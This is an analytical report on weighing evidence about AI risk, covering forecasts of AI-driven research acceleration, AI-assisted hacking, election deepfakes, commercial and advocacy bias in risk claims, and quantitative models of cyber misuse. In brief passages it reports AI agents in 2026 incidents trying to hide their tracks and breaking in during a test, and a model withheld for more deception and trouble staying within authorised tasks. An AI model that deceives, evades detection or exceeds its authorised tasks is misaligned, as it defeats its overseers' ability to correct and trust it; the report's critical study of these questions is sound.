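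The figure of 1.7 comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the share applies on a multiplicative scale, the part due to AI is:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to extend recent trends. Most put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in 2027, and one, based on how much faster employees say AI makes them, put it in mid-2028. The methods are not independent, because several start from the same estimate or from Anthropic's own figures.

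Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The measure of progress also came from well-specified tests. Kapoor and colleagues think AI has advanced furthest on such tasks and that its performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

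Two weeks later, OpenAI published more data about itself and found a much smaller effect. Its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster than Epoch's figure for the industry since late 2024, which is 14 points a year. The two periods differ, and Anthropic may be ahead, but the comparison is a reason not to treat METR's estimate as typical of the industry.

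The same data show real gains in what the agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks employees gave the agents. Employees also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people.

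Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI finds more efficient ways to train AI, which leads to still better AI. Kokotajlo expects this loop to greatly accelerate progress once AI can do all the research. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that the loop would continue through many rounds of improvement while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Nobody has observed such a loop at full strength, so the early signs matter most. If METR repeated its study in 2027 and found progress at four times the historical pace with little extra compute, Erdil's position would be much harder to hold.

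The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that little had changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. At that time, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. When METR's estimate came out, they concluded that the model had been wrong. They were right to revise it, but METR's estimate could also be too high, and at the low end of METR's range the result would hardly be surprising.

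The commentator Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but calls it a clear mistake to treat the chance of superintelligence that year as negligible.

The outcome in 2029 will be a fair test of the forecasts, but not a decisive one. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that such AI will have appeared by then, and Erdil gives 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 60% and no such AI has appeared, a reader who trusted both equally at first should favour Erdil by two to one, because Erdil gave that result an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. If it has appeared, the reader should favour Kokotajlo by three to one. A deliberate slowdown would make the test invalid, so it would help if the forecasters said in advance what would count as one.

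Some nearer predictions are easier to check. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) from September. The company would judge its own success, as it did when it announced that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern".

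### Claims that changed status

Before 2025, official assessments mostly treated AI-assisted hacking as a forecast. In January 2024, for example, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. By the end of 2026, investigators had logs, decoy records and named criminal groups as evidence of AI-assisted hacking, and some of the harm had been measured. This evidence did not confirm every claim about AI and hacking, and Amodei's swarm is as speculative as before.

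Before 2024, when more countries held national elections than in any previous year, many people warned that the results would be swung by deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The warning was plausible, and there were early signs of the threat. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary.

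The warning was also about a particular year, so researchers could check it. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They judged that about half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though its researchers said they had too little data to be sure.

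To overturn a lead of one percentage point, deepfakes would have to make about 0.5% of all voters switch sides, since each switch narrows the gap by two votes. If one voter in ten saw a convincing fake, one in twenty of those viewers would have to switch because of it. That large an effect seems implausible for one video in a campaign full of other messages, but less so in a small local race, where fewer reporters are around to expose a fake.

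The finding for 2024 applies to the tools and habits of that year. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are too recent for research that links what voters saw to how they voted. Such a study would need social media platforms' records of who saw which fakes, and a comparison with similar voters who saw none. A count of deepfakes in circulation would not show whether they changed any votes.

An older forecast failed in much the same way. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 review, *Introducing AI 2027*, found much of it a reasonable history of the years that followed. But the surge of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. He was better at forecasting what AI would be able to do than how people would use it, a question Kapoor and Narayanan think forecasters neglect.

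### How Kapoor and Narayanan changed their view

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their original position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They rejected the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

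After the incidents of 2026 they revised several parts of it. They had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing a model, as opposed to releasing it widely, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate its progress in hacking. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

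They still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm, giving society time to respond. They think 2026 supports it because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks, the harm was relatively small, and the public reaction was fierce. They consider it an open question, and a test of their framework, whether companies will now change their behaviour.

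The evidence for continuity has a weakness, because the public knows only about incidents that somebody detected. Agents that hid their tracks well would not appear in the record, so the known cases will tend to involve clumsy agents whether or not the hypothesis is true. A serious incident with no smaller ones before it would count against the hypothesis, and so would the discovery that agents had been active for months in a system whose owners believed it was secure. Companies could look for the second kind of evidence now by letting outside investigators search the logs of past tests for activity that nobody noticed at the time.

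## How commercial interest and advocacy distort risk assessments

Almost everyone who produces evidence about AI risk has something to gain or lose from the result. AI companies test models they also sell, and security firms count the attacks they offer to prevent. Campaign groups raise money by describing dangers, and sceptics' reputations suffer if those dangers turn out to be real. These interests can skew an assessment without anyone lying, because they can affect which questions get funded, which findings are made public, how numbers are worded, who gets access to check them and who repeats them.

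### Eight gangs and an 80% figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four writers worked with MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper advised companies to build AI into their defences.

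The paper's 80% figure comes from counting every attack by eight criminal groups that it classed as users of AI. Those groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks in its data, or 80.83%. Under this method, all of a gang's attacks would count as AI-driven even if it had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note. The table shows the count for each group and the source that the paper lists beside it.

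| Group | Attacks counted | Source listed for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article warning that the group might use AI in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Blog post by the security company Darktrace |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page by the security company Halcyon about one attack |
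| FunkSec | 74 | Report by the security company Check Point on a group "powered by AI" |

Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, points out that none of the government advisories cited in the report mentions AI. The report lists those advisories as its sources for four groups, which account for 1,707 attacks. Without them, the count of AI-powered attacks falls to 565, or 20% of the total. FunkSec is the only group whose source has a title that describes it as already using AI, and its 74 attacks make up less than 3% of the total. Siegel and colleagues also called WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered, although those 2017 outbreaks spread through a known Windows flaw and used no AI.

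The claim grew stronger as it moved from the paper's body to its summary and then to the press. The body attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the summary describes them as driven by AI. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), published on a security news site, stated that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

The criticism came in late October. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping WannaCry, said the method made him laugh even harder than the title. MIT Sloan took the paper down and promised a revised version, as Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also reports. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware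 is increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. These points are reasonable, but none depends on the 80% figure.

Both the paper and its critics had commercial ties. A security vendor helped write the paper, and the MIT programme that published it is a consortium that companies pay to join, according to Gooding. The press had little reason to doubt a famous university. Gooding's own article appeared on the site of Socket, which also sells security software. The critics' objection still carried weight because anyone could check the advisories for the word "AI".

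By contrast, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told Vicens in May 2026 that most threats still did not rely on AI at all. Kaiser works for Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware and might have benefited from claiming the opposite. That makes the remark more credible, though Halcyon may have little to gain either way, since it stops ransomware whether or not criminals used AI to make it.

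Public officials with nothing to sell can also overstate a case, as the FBI did when its ARTEX alert described attempted sign-ins as access. Claims from a government source should therefore be judged, like a vendor's, by the evidence it has released.

### The charge of marketing by fear

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, then released it nine months later. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the people behind the original announcement included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. He calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and thinks Anthropic repeated it with Mythos.

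Sam Altman made the best-known version of the charge. On a podcast in April 2026, he compared Anthropic to someone who announces a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to chosen customers, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. He suggested that fear was an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few. Altman has a clear interest in making the charge, since he runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which Amodei left to found Anthropic. He was also wrong about who was giving money to whom, since Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits, although companies also use free samples as marketing. Altman conceded that some safety worries are legitimate and that some future models will need a different kind of release. Within months, OpenAI had put two of its own models in its highest risk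 class for cybersecurity.

Other critics had different stakes. NewsX quoted Yann LeCun, whom it described as Meta's chief AI scientist, calling the reaction to Mythos "BS from self-delusion". LeCun had already left Meta to start a company that pursues an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think language models are overrated. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, discusses a similar accusation from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and prominent venture capitalist. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher with no obvious commercial stake, said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable.

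The accusation that Anthropic exaggerates AI risk for commercial gain is easy to believe, because Vicens reported that the company's framing of Mythos raised both the perceived threat and its own stature. According to Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*, some people read the restricted release as posturing before Anthropic's stock market listing. In July, Anthropic ran a commercial about asking "hard questions", which Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took as a hint that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic presumably expected the commercial to help its brand.

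One way to judge whether a warning is sincere is to look at what the person giving it loses. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos, which suggests it took the danger seriously. But Vicens also reported that the model's heavy computing demands limited who could use it. If Anthropic couldn't have served millions of customers anyway, it gave up fewer sales than it seemed to.

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend who thinks outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear used as advertising, and that this is a reason for government oversight. The friend is probably right that outsiders cannot judge the motives, since Anthropic's staff may have been both sincerely worried and pleased by the publicity. Outsiders can check the claims about the model much more easily than the motives behind them.

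### An interested claim can be true

In Ingram's version of the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy sells shares in the wolf. Ingram adds that most people who use the story forget that the wolf did come. Rejecting a claim because of who made it is the genetic fallacy. A claimant's interest in the outcome is a reason to look for better evidence, and by June 2026 such evidence existed for Mythos. Epoch AI's review supported the half of Anthropic's claim about building exploits but left the half about finding flaws unproven.

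The sceptics' record is also mixed. The day after the announcement, Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. One reason was that Anthropic had switched off a protection called sandboxing in the system it attacked, which did limit what the result showed. Another was that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models, but later tests of exploit building contradicted this. Those tests also contradicted Schneier's view that smaller models were just as capable, at least at building exploits.

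Altman's charge was about Anthropic's motive, which none of these tests measure. Even if he was right, Mythos would still be better at writing exploits than any model before it. A warning can be both marketing and accurate, though people often treat "this is marketing" as an answer to "this is dangerous".

Rob Wiblin is an unusual case of an advocate who publicly corrected himself. He hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on problems such as AI risk. In April he described Mythos as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later withdrew the claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He had reasoned that the model seemed to match the best state hacking groups, and that such groups can get into any normal device with effort. But few groups have ever broken into an iPhone remotely, and Anthropic had not released enough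 to show that Mythos could turn the flaws it found into full break-ins on updated Windows, Mac or Linux machines. He still thought AI had become a very serious matter for cybersecurity, and the evidence since then supports that view.

### Playing risks down

AI companies can also gain from making risks look small, especially when lawmakers propose rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. It favours light national regulation over a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic, another AI company, later gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. According to one analysis, the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms, while groups campaigning for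 safety did well.

Election spending is weak evidence of whether a risk is real. It affects assessments through the arguments it pays to spread, which can also be exaggerated, usually about the burden of rules. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models and that the governor later vetoed. Some investors claimed that it would send startup founders to jail. An early version did make developers certify some statements under penalty of perjury, so a founder who knowingly lied could in theory have faced prosecution. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the investors' claim a misrepresentation. As with the ransomware figure, people repeated a narrow fact without its conditions.

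Anthropic's position is harder to classify because the company warns about AI and has also tried to shape the rules for it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let outside evaluators check models without a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

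The obvious reading is that Anthropic advertises danger to the public and asks lawmakers for light regulation. But the company also had some reason to want a judge between itself and officials who could block its products. According to Vicens, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while other parts of the government were clamouring for access to Mythos. Readers can't tell from the text of the bill which motive was stronger, but they can compare the size of the danger Anthropic describes with the size of the powers it would grant.

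### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Independent evaluators are supposed to correct for developers' commercial interest, but they need access to the developers' models, and some need their funding. A developer can decide who tests an unreleased model, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about getting access next time.

The clearest case involves Epoch AI, whose estimates appear throughout this report. In 2024 Epoch built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed this in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch later said it should have been more open. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but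 readers could not take the funding into account when the benchmark first appeared.

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Companies can also influence assessments by controlling what evaluators publish. METR stated in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication because the company had shared sensitive information. During METR's later work inside Anthropic, the company redacted the most important evidence. METR disclosed both restrictions, so readers can discount the results, but they can't know what the reports left out.

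The AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it too relies on developers for early access. It still described Mythos Preview more modestly than Anthropic did. Anthropic announced a "leap", while the institute called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Evaluators may also overstate risks. An organisation that exists to test for dangerous abilities attracts more money and attention when it finds them, which is a reason to trust its less alarming results, such as Irregular's findings on evasion.

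### Worst cases and the people who fund them

Campaign groups want action, so they tend to choose the most alarming number they can defend. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. A different set of respondents, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%.

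In a 2022 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. When a separate question asked about the same outcome resulting from loss of control over AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The difference must come from chance, from the wording or from who happened to receive each question. In a widely watched talk in 2023, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, cited the higher figure, saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,300 researchers, of whom 738 replied, and only some of those received that question, so the claim was based on half of the small group who answered it.

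Headlines can also distort a careful statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Altman and Amodei. In *VET*, an analysis of how people talk about AI, Morris (2026) suggests that some signatories may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. Press coverage, however, implied that experts thought extinction might be near.

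Funding can also bias safety research, though more subtly. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is one of the field's largest private funders. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, has been a major funder of 80,000 Hours, and has paid for a good deal of research on how AI might cause a catastrophe. It can influence findings without dictating them, because people who already consider catastrophe plausible are more likely to apply, and a researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible would have no obvious next project.

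The amount of research about AI catastrophe is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The quality of a particular argument or experiment is a separate matter. The amount of research suggesting that AI is safe is also poor evidence, since companies that want to sell AI employ far more researchers than safety groups do.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside this community, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk. An essay there, *Against credulous AI hype*, argues that Wiblin's coverage of Mythos substituted hype for analysis. It cites his use of Anthropic's soaring revenue as a proxy for how useful its models had become. Revenue reflects usefulness to some extent, but it also depends on prices, competitors and how much computing power the company can find.

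### The same scrutiny for dismissal

People who think warnings about AI are overblown cite Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), a review of 81 academic papers. In September 2024, the researchers searched two large databases of scholarly journals for papers on AI and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over the future. They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts, and discarded 29 of those on closer reading. At least two of the researchers read each remaining paper.

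The reviewers found that many papers defined AI by comparison with humans, and that a considerable share brought in consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire them. The papers usually left artificial general intelligence vague. Many calculated the probability or date of a catastrophe, which the reviewers think makes guesses look precise. Almost no papers considered the chips, power, money and politics that AI depends on. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that physical bottlenecks would slow any runaway improvement.

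These are useful criticisms of the papers, but Bareis and colleagues also conclude that the futures in them are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers should treat as a priority. The review doesn't support that conclusion, because better arguments for these dangers may exist, and much of the best work on the subject never appears in the journals they searched. They acknowledge that their databases miss some publications and some views, and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Epoch AI's estimates of chip and power limits, for example, provide what they found missing, but Epoch publishes mostly on its own website.

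Bareis and colleagues interpreted the papers instead of scoring them, and they mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" without giving a count, so a reader can't tell whether a fault appears in 20 papers or 60. Their search also predates the incidents of 2026. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policy, although he is a prominent opponent of such warnings, and Morris uses Andreessen's manifesto as an example of AI hype. The German research ministry funded the work, and the reviewers declared no competing interests. Like any researchers, they have a professional viewpoint. They work in a tradition that studies technology through its social setting, and they faulted the papers for leaving that setting out.

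In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues more forcefully for dismissal but uses evidence less well. One argument is that returns are diminishing, because models' yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores near the maximum cannot keep rising by 16 points a year. Improving from 80% to 90% halves a model's errors, and so does improving from 90% to 95%, though the gain in points is half as large.

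El Louadi also notes that nobody has seen a machine improve itself without limit in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea, and thinks this should make people more sceptical. Only the years in which this could have happened justify more scepticism. For most of that time no computer could write a working program from a description, so the absence of self-improving AI in 1985 is not evidence about whether it could appear in 2027.

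The paper then sorts risks into observable and speculative ones, and lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as observable. That figure is a forecast of jobs AI might affect, which may prove accurate, but nobody has observed 300 million people losing their work. El Louadi applies a strict standard to the risks the paper rejects and a loose one to those it endorses, while many campaigners do the reverse.

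A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about risk, criticises the editorial for neglecting a basic principle of safety: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics who dismiss extinction from AI would therefore have to show that it is extremely improbable, and calling it hypothetical doesn't do that. However, the principle also lets anyone demand attention by imagining a large enough disaster, so it works best for claims that come with a causal path and early signs.

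### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings about existential risk from AI draw attention away from biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Then they asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

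In all groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The existential headlines raised their belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms.

The word "consistently" matters because one result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if none of the effects were real, about three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the result just missed significance. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which was compatible with no effect.

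The finding is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger leaves less for others. The experiments didn't test whether warnings of extinction take up lawmakers' time, research grants or newspaper space, which are more likely to be limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition. To test this, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and laws before and after the warnings became prominent. The experiments also measured attitudes immediately after people read a few headlines, and several years of coverage may have a different effect.

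### Checks that work

Disclosure is the easiest check, and it has to come early. A reader who knows that a vendor helped write a paper can examine its figures more carefully. But disclosure doesn't correct errors by itself. Siegel and colleagues named Safe Security on the first page, and the 80% figure still circulated for months.

A claim against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, though how much depends on what the speaker loses by making it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Companies rarely invent defects in their own products, so the decision is strong evidence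 that the model behaved badly in tests.

OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that its standards are high enough. Outsiders didn't see the full results, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed it by only weeks. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the company over possible consumer protection violations, which gave it a reason to look careful. None of this proves that OpenAI made the decision for appearances. To judge the standards, outsiders would need to know what they are and how often OpenAI has released a model that narrowly passed.

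Independent replication helps most when the people who repeat a test have different interests from those who first ran it. If Anthropic, a rival developer and a government institute all find that a model can do something, a shared commercial motive is an unlikely explanation, though they could still share an error if they all used the same benchmark. Replication also requires access to the model, so a developer that shows it only to chosen partners delays replication. Critics of the ransomware paper didn't need such access, because they could check its claims using only its list of sources.

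Registering predictions in advance stops people from later choosing the result that suits them. Hoes and Gilardi registered theirs before each study, so readers can see how many questions they asked. Anthropic did something similar for flaws it couldn't yet disclose by publishing a hash of each report, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. Once owners have fixed the flaw, Anthropic can release the report, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that it had the same text in April. Wiblin saw this as a sign of confidence, since Anthropic's credibility would suffer if it couldn't back up its claims.

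The hashes prove when Anthropic wrote the reports, but not that the flaws in them were real or serious. The company could release its best findings and withhold the rest. The check is complete only if someone counts how many hashes are eventually matched to a published, confirmed flaw.

Finally, a reader can compare what a company tells different audiences. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high risk" category of the EU's AI law, which would have brought stricter duties. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences for future models stronger than GPT-3. But someone who had heard only the Senate testimony would have been misled about what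 OpenAI was asking governments to do.

Statements to investors are also worth comparing, because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors. But lawyers list almost every conceivable danger in a share prospectus to protect the company from later complaints that it failed to disclose a risk, so a line about catastrophic misuse doesn't mean that the managers expect it. Statements that cost the company money are more informative, such as a forecast of lower sales because it intends to hold models back.

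## Turning evidence into an estimate of harm

Test scores, records of attacks and uplift studies come in different units, so nobody can simply add them up. A risk estimate converts them into one quantity, usually money or lives lost in a year. For harm that people do on purpose, the basic formula is:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

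Expected harm is an average over many imagined years, so any one year may be much better or worse. The marginal risk of AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that 200 criminal groups each try 10 attacks a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million:

200 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $100 million

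AI then lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 6%:

200 × 15 × 0.06 × $1 million = $180 million

The marginal risk is $80 million a year. Now suppose that companies start installing security fixes faster, which cuts the success rate from 6% to 4.5%:

200 × 15 × 0.045 × $1 million = $135 million

The marginal risk of AI is greater than the $35 million rise in harm from its original level, because faster fixes would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If the fixes cut those attackers' success rate by a quarter too, from 5% to 3.75%, harm without AI would be $75 million, and AI would account for $60 million of the current $135 million.

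The increase in attempts adds more to the estimate than the increase in the success rate. On its own, the rise from 10 attempts to 15 would take the harm from $100 million to $150 million, while the rise in the success rate would take it only to $120 million. After the faster fixes, a smaller share of attempts succeeds than before AI, but the harm is still 35% higher because attackers try more often. If attempts stayed at 15, fixes would have to lower the success rate to 3.3% to bring the harm back to $100 million.

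A different term may cause most of the uncertainty. If the loss per success could be anywhere from $200,000 to $5 million, the $180 million estimate becomes a range from $36 million to $900 million, and no hacking test would narrow that range.

### Replacing invented numbers with estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for filling in the formula. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes better risk management in the AI industry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to hacking.

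The first step is to choose representative scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For hacking, Murray and colleagues drew up short lists of each, which gave 560 combinations, and kept nine. These range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state unit that steals weapons designs. The researchers dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists attacking power grids, and scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference.

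In the second step, they split each scenario into the four terms of the formula and break the chance of success into stages. In the third, they set a baseline without AI, using past incidents, published statistics and a review by a security expert. The table shows part of the baseline for a ransomware gang that attacks a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in a public website.

| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
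|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |

Each figure assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, so the chance of getting through all eight is the product of the figures, about 8%. If AI raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75%, the overall chance would rise by half, to 12%. If AI made data gathering certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise by only a ninth, because that stage already succeeds 90% of the time.

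The fourth step is to pick key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as test scores, that stand in for terms in the estimate. A suitable test must resemble the attack stage in question and leave room for better scores, and researchers must trust it. Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen hacking benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

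In the fifth step, experts link scores to harm. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate how likely a gang with full access to an AI model would be to succeed at a given stage of the scenario if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and revise them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, tried this on a single stage of one scenario.

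The last step is a simulation in which a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each term from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The results form a range of estimates for the yearly harm, which shows the uncertainty that a single figure leaves out. This range is narrower than the one from multiplying all the lowest or all the highest values. For the eight stages in the table, multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2% and multiplying the highest gives 47%.

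### What the hacking models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the leading AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Murray and colleagues had removed scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. In most scenarios, the estimate was higher still for a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

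The two exceptions were espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the harm. One explanation is that current tools hinder skilled attackers. The other is that the reduction is a side effect of the calculation. The estimates with AI had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

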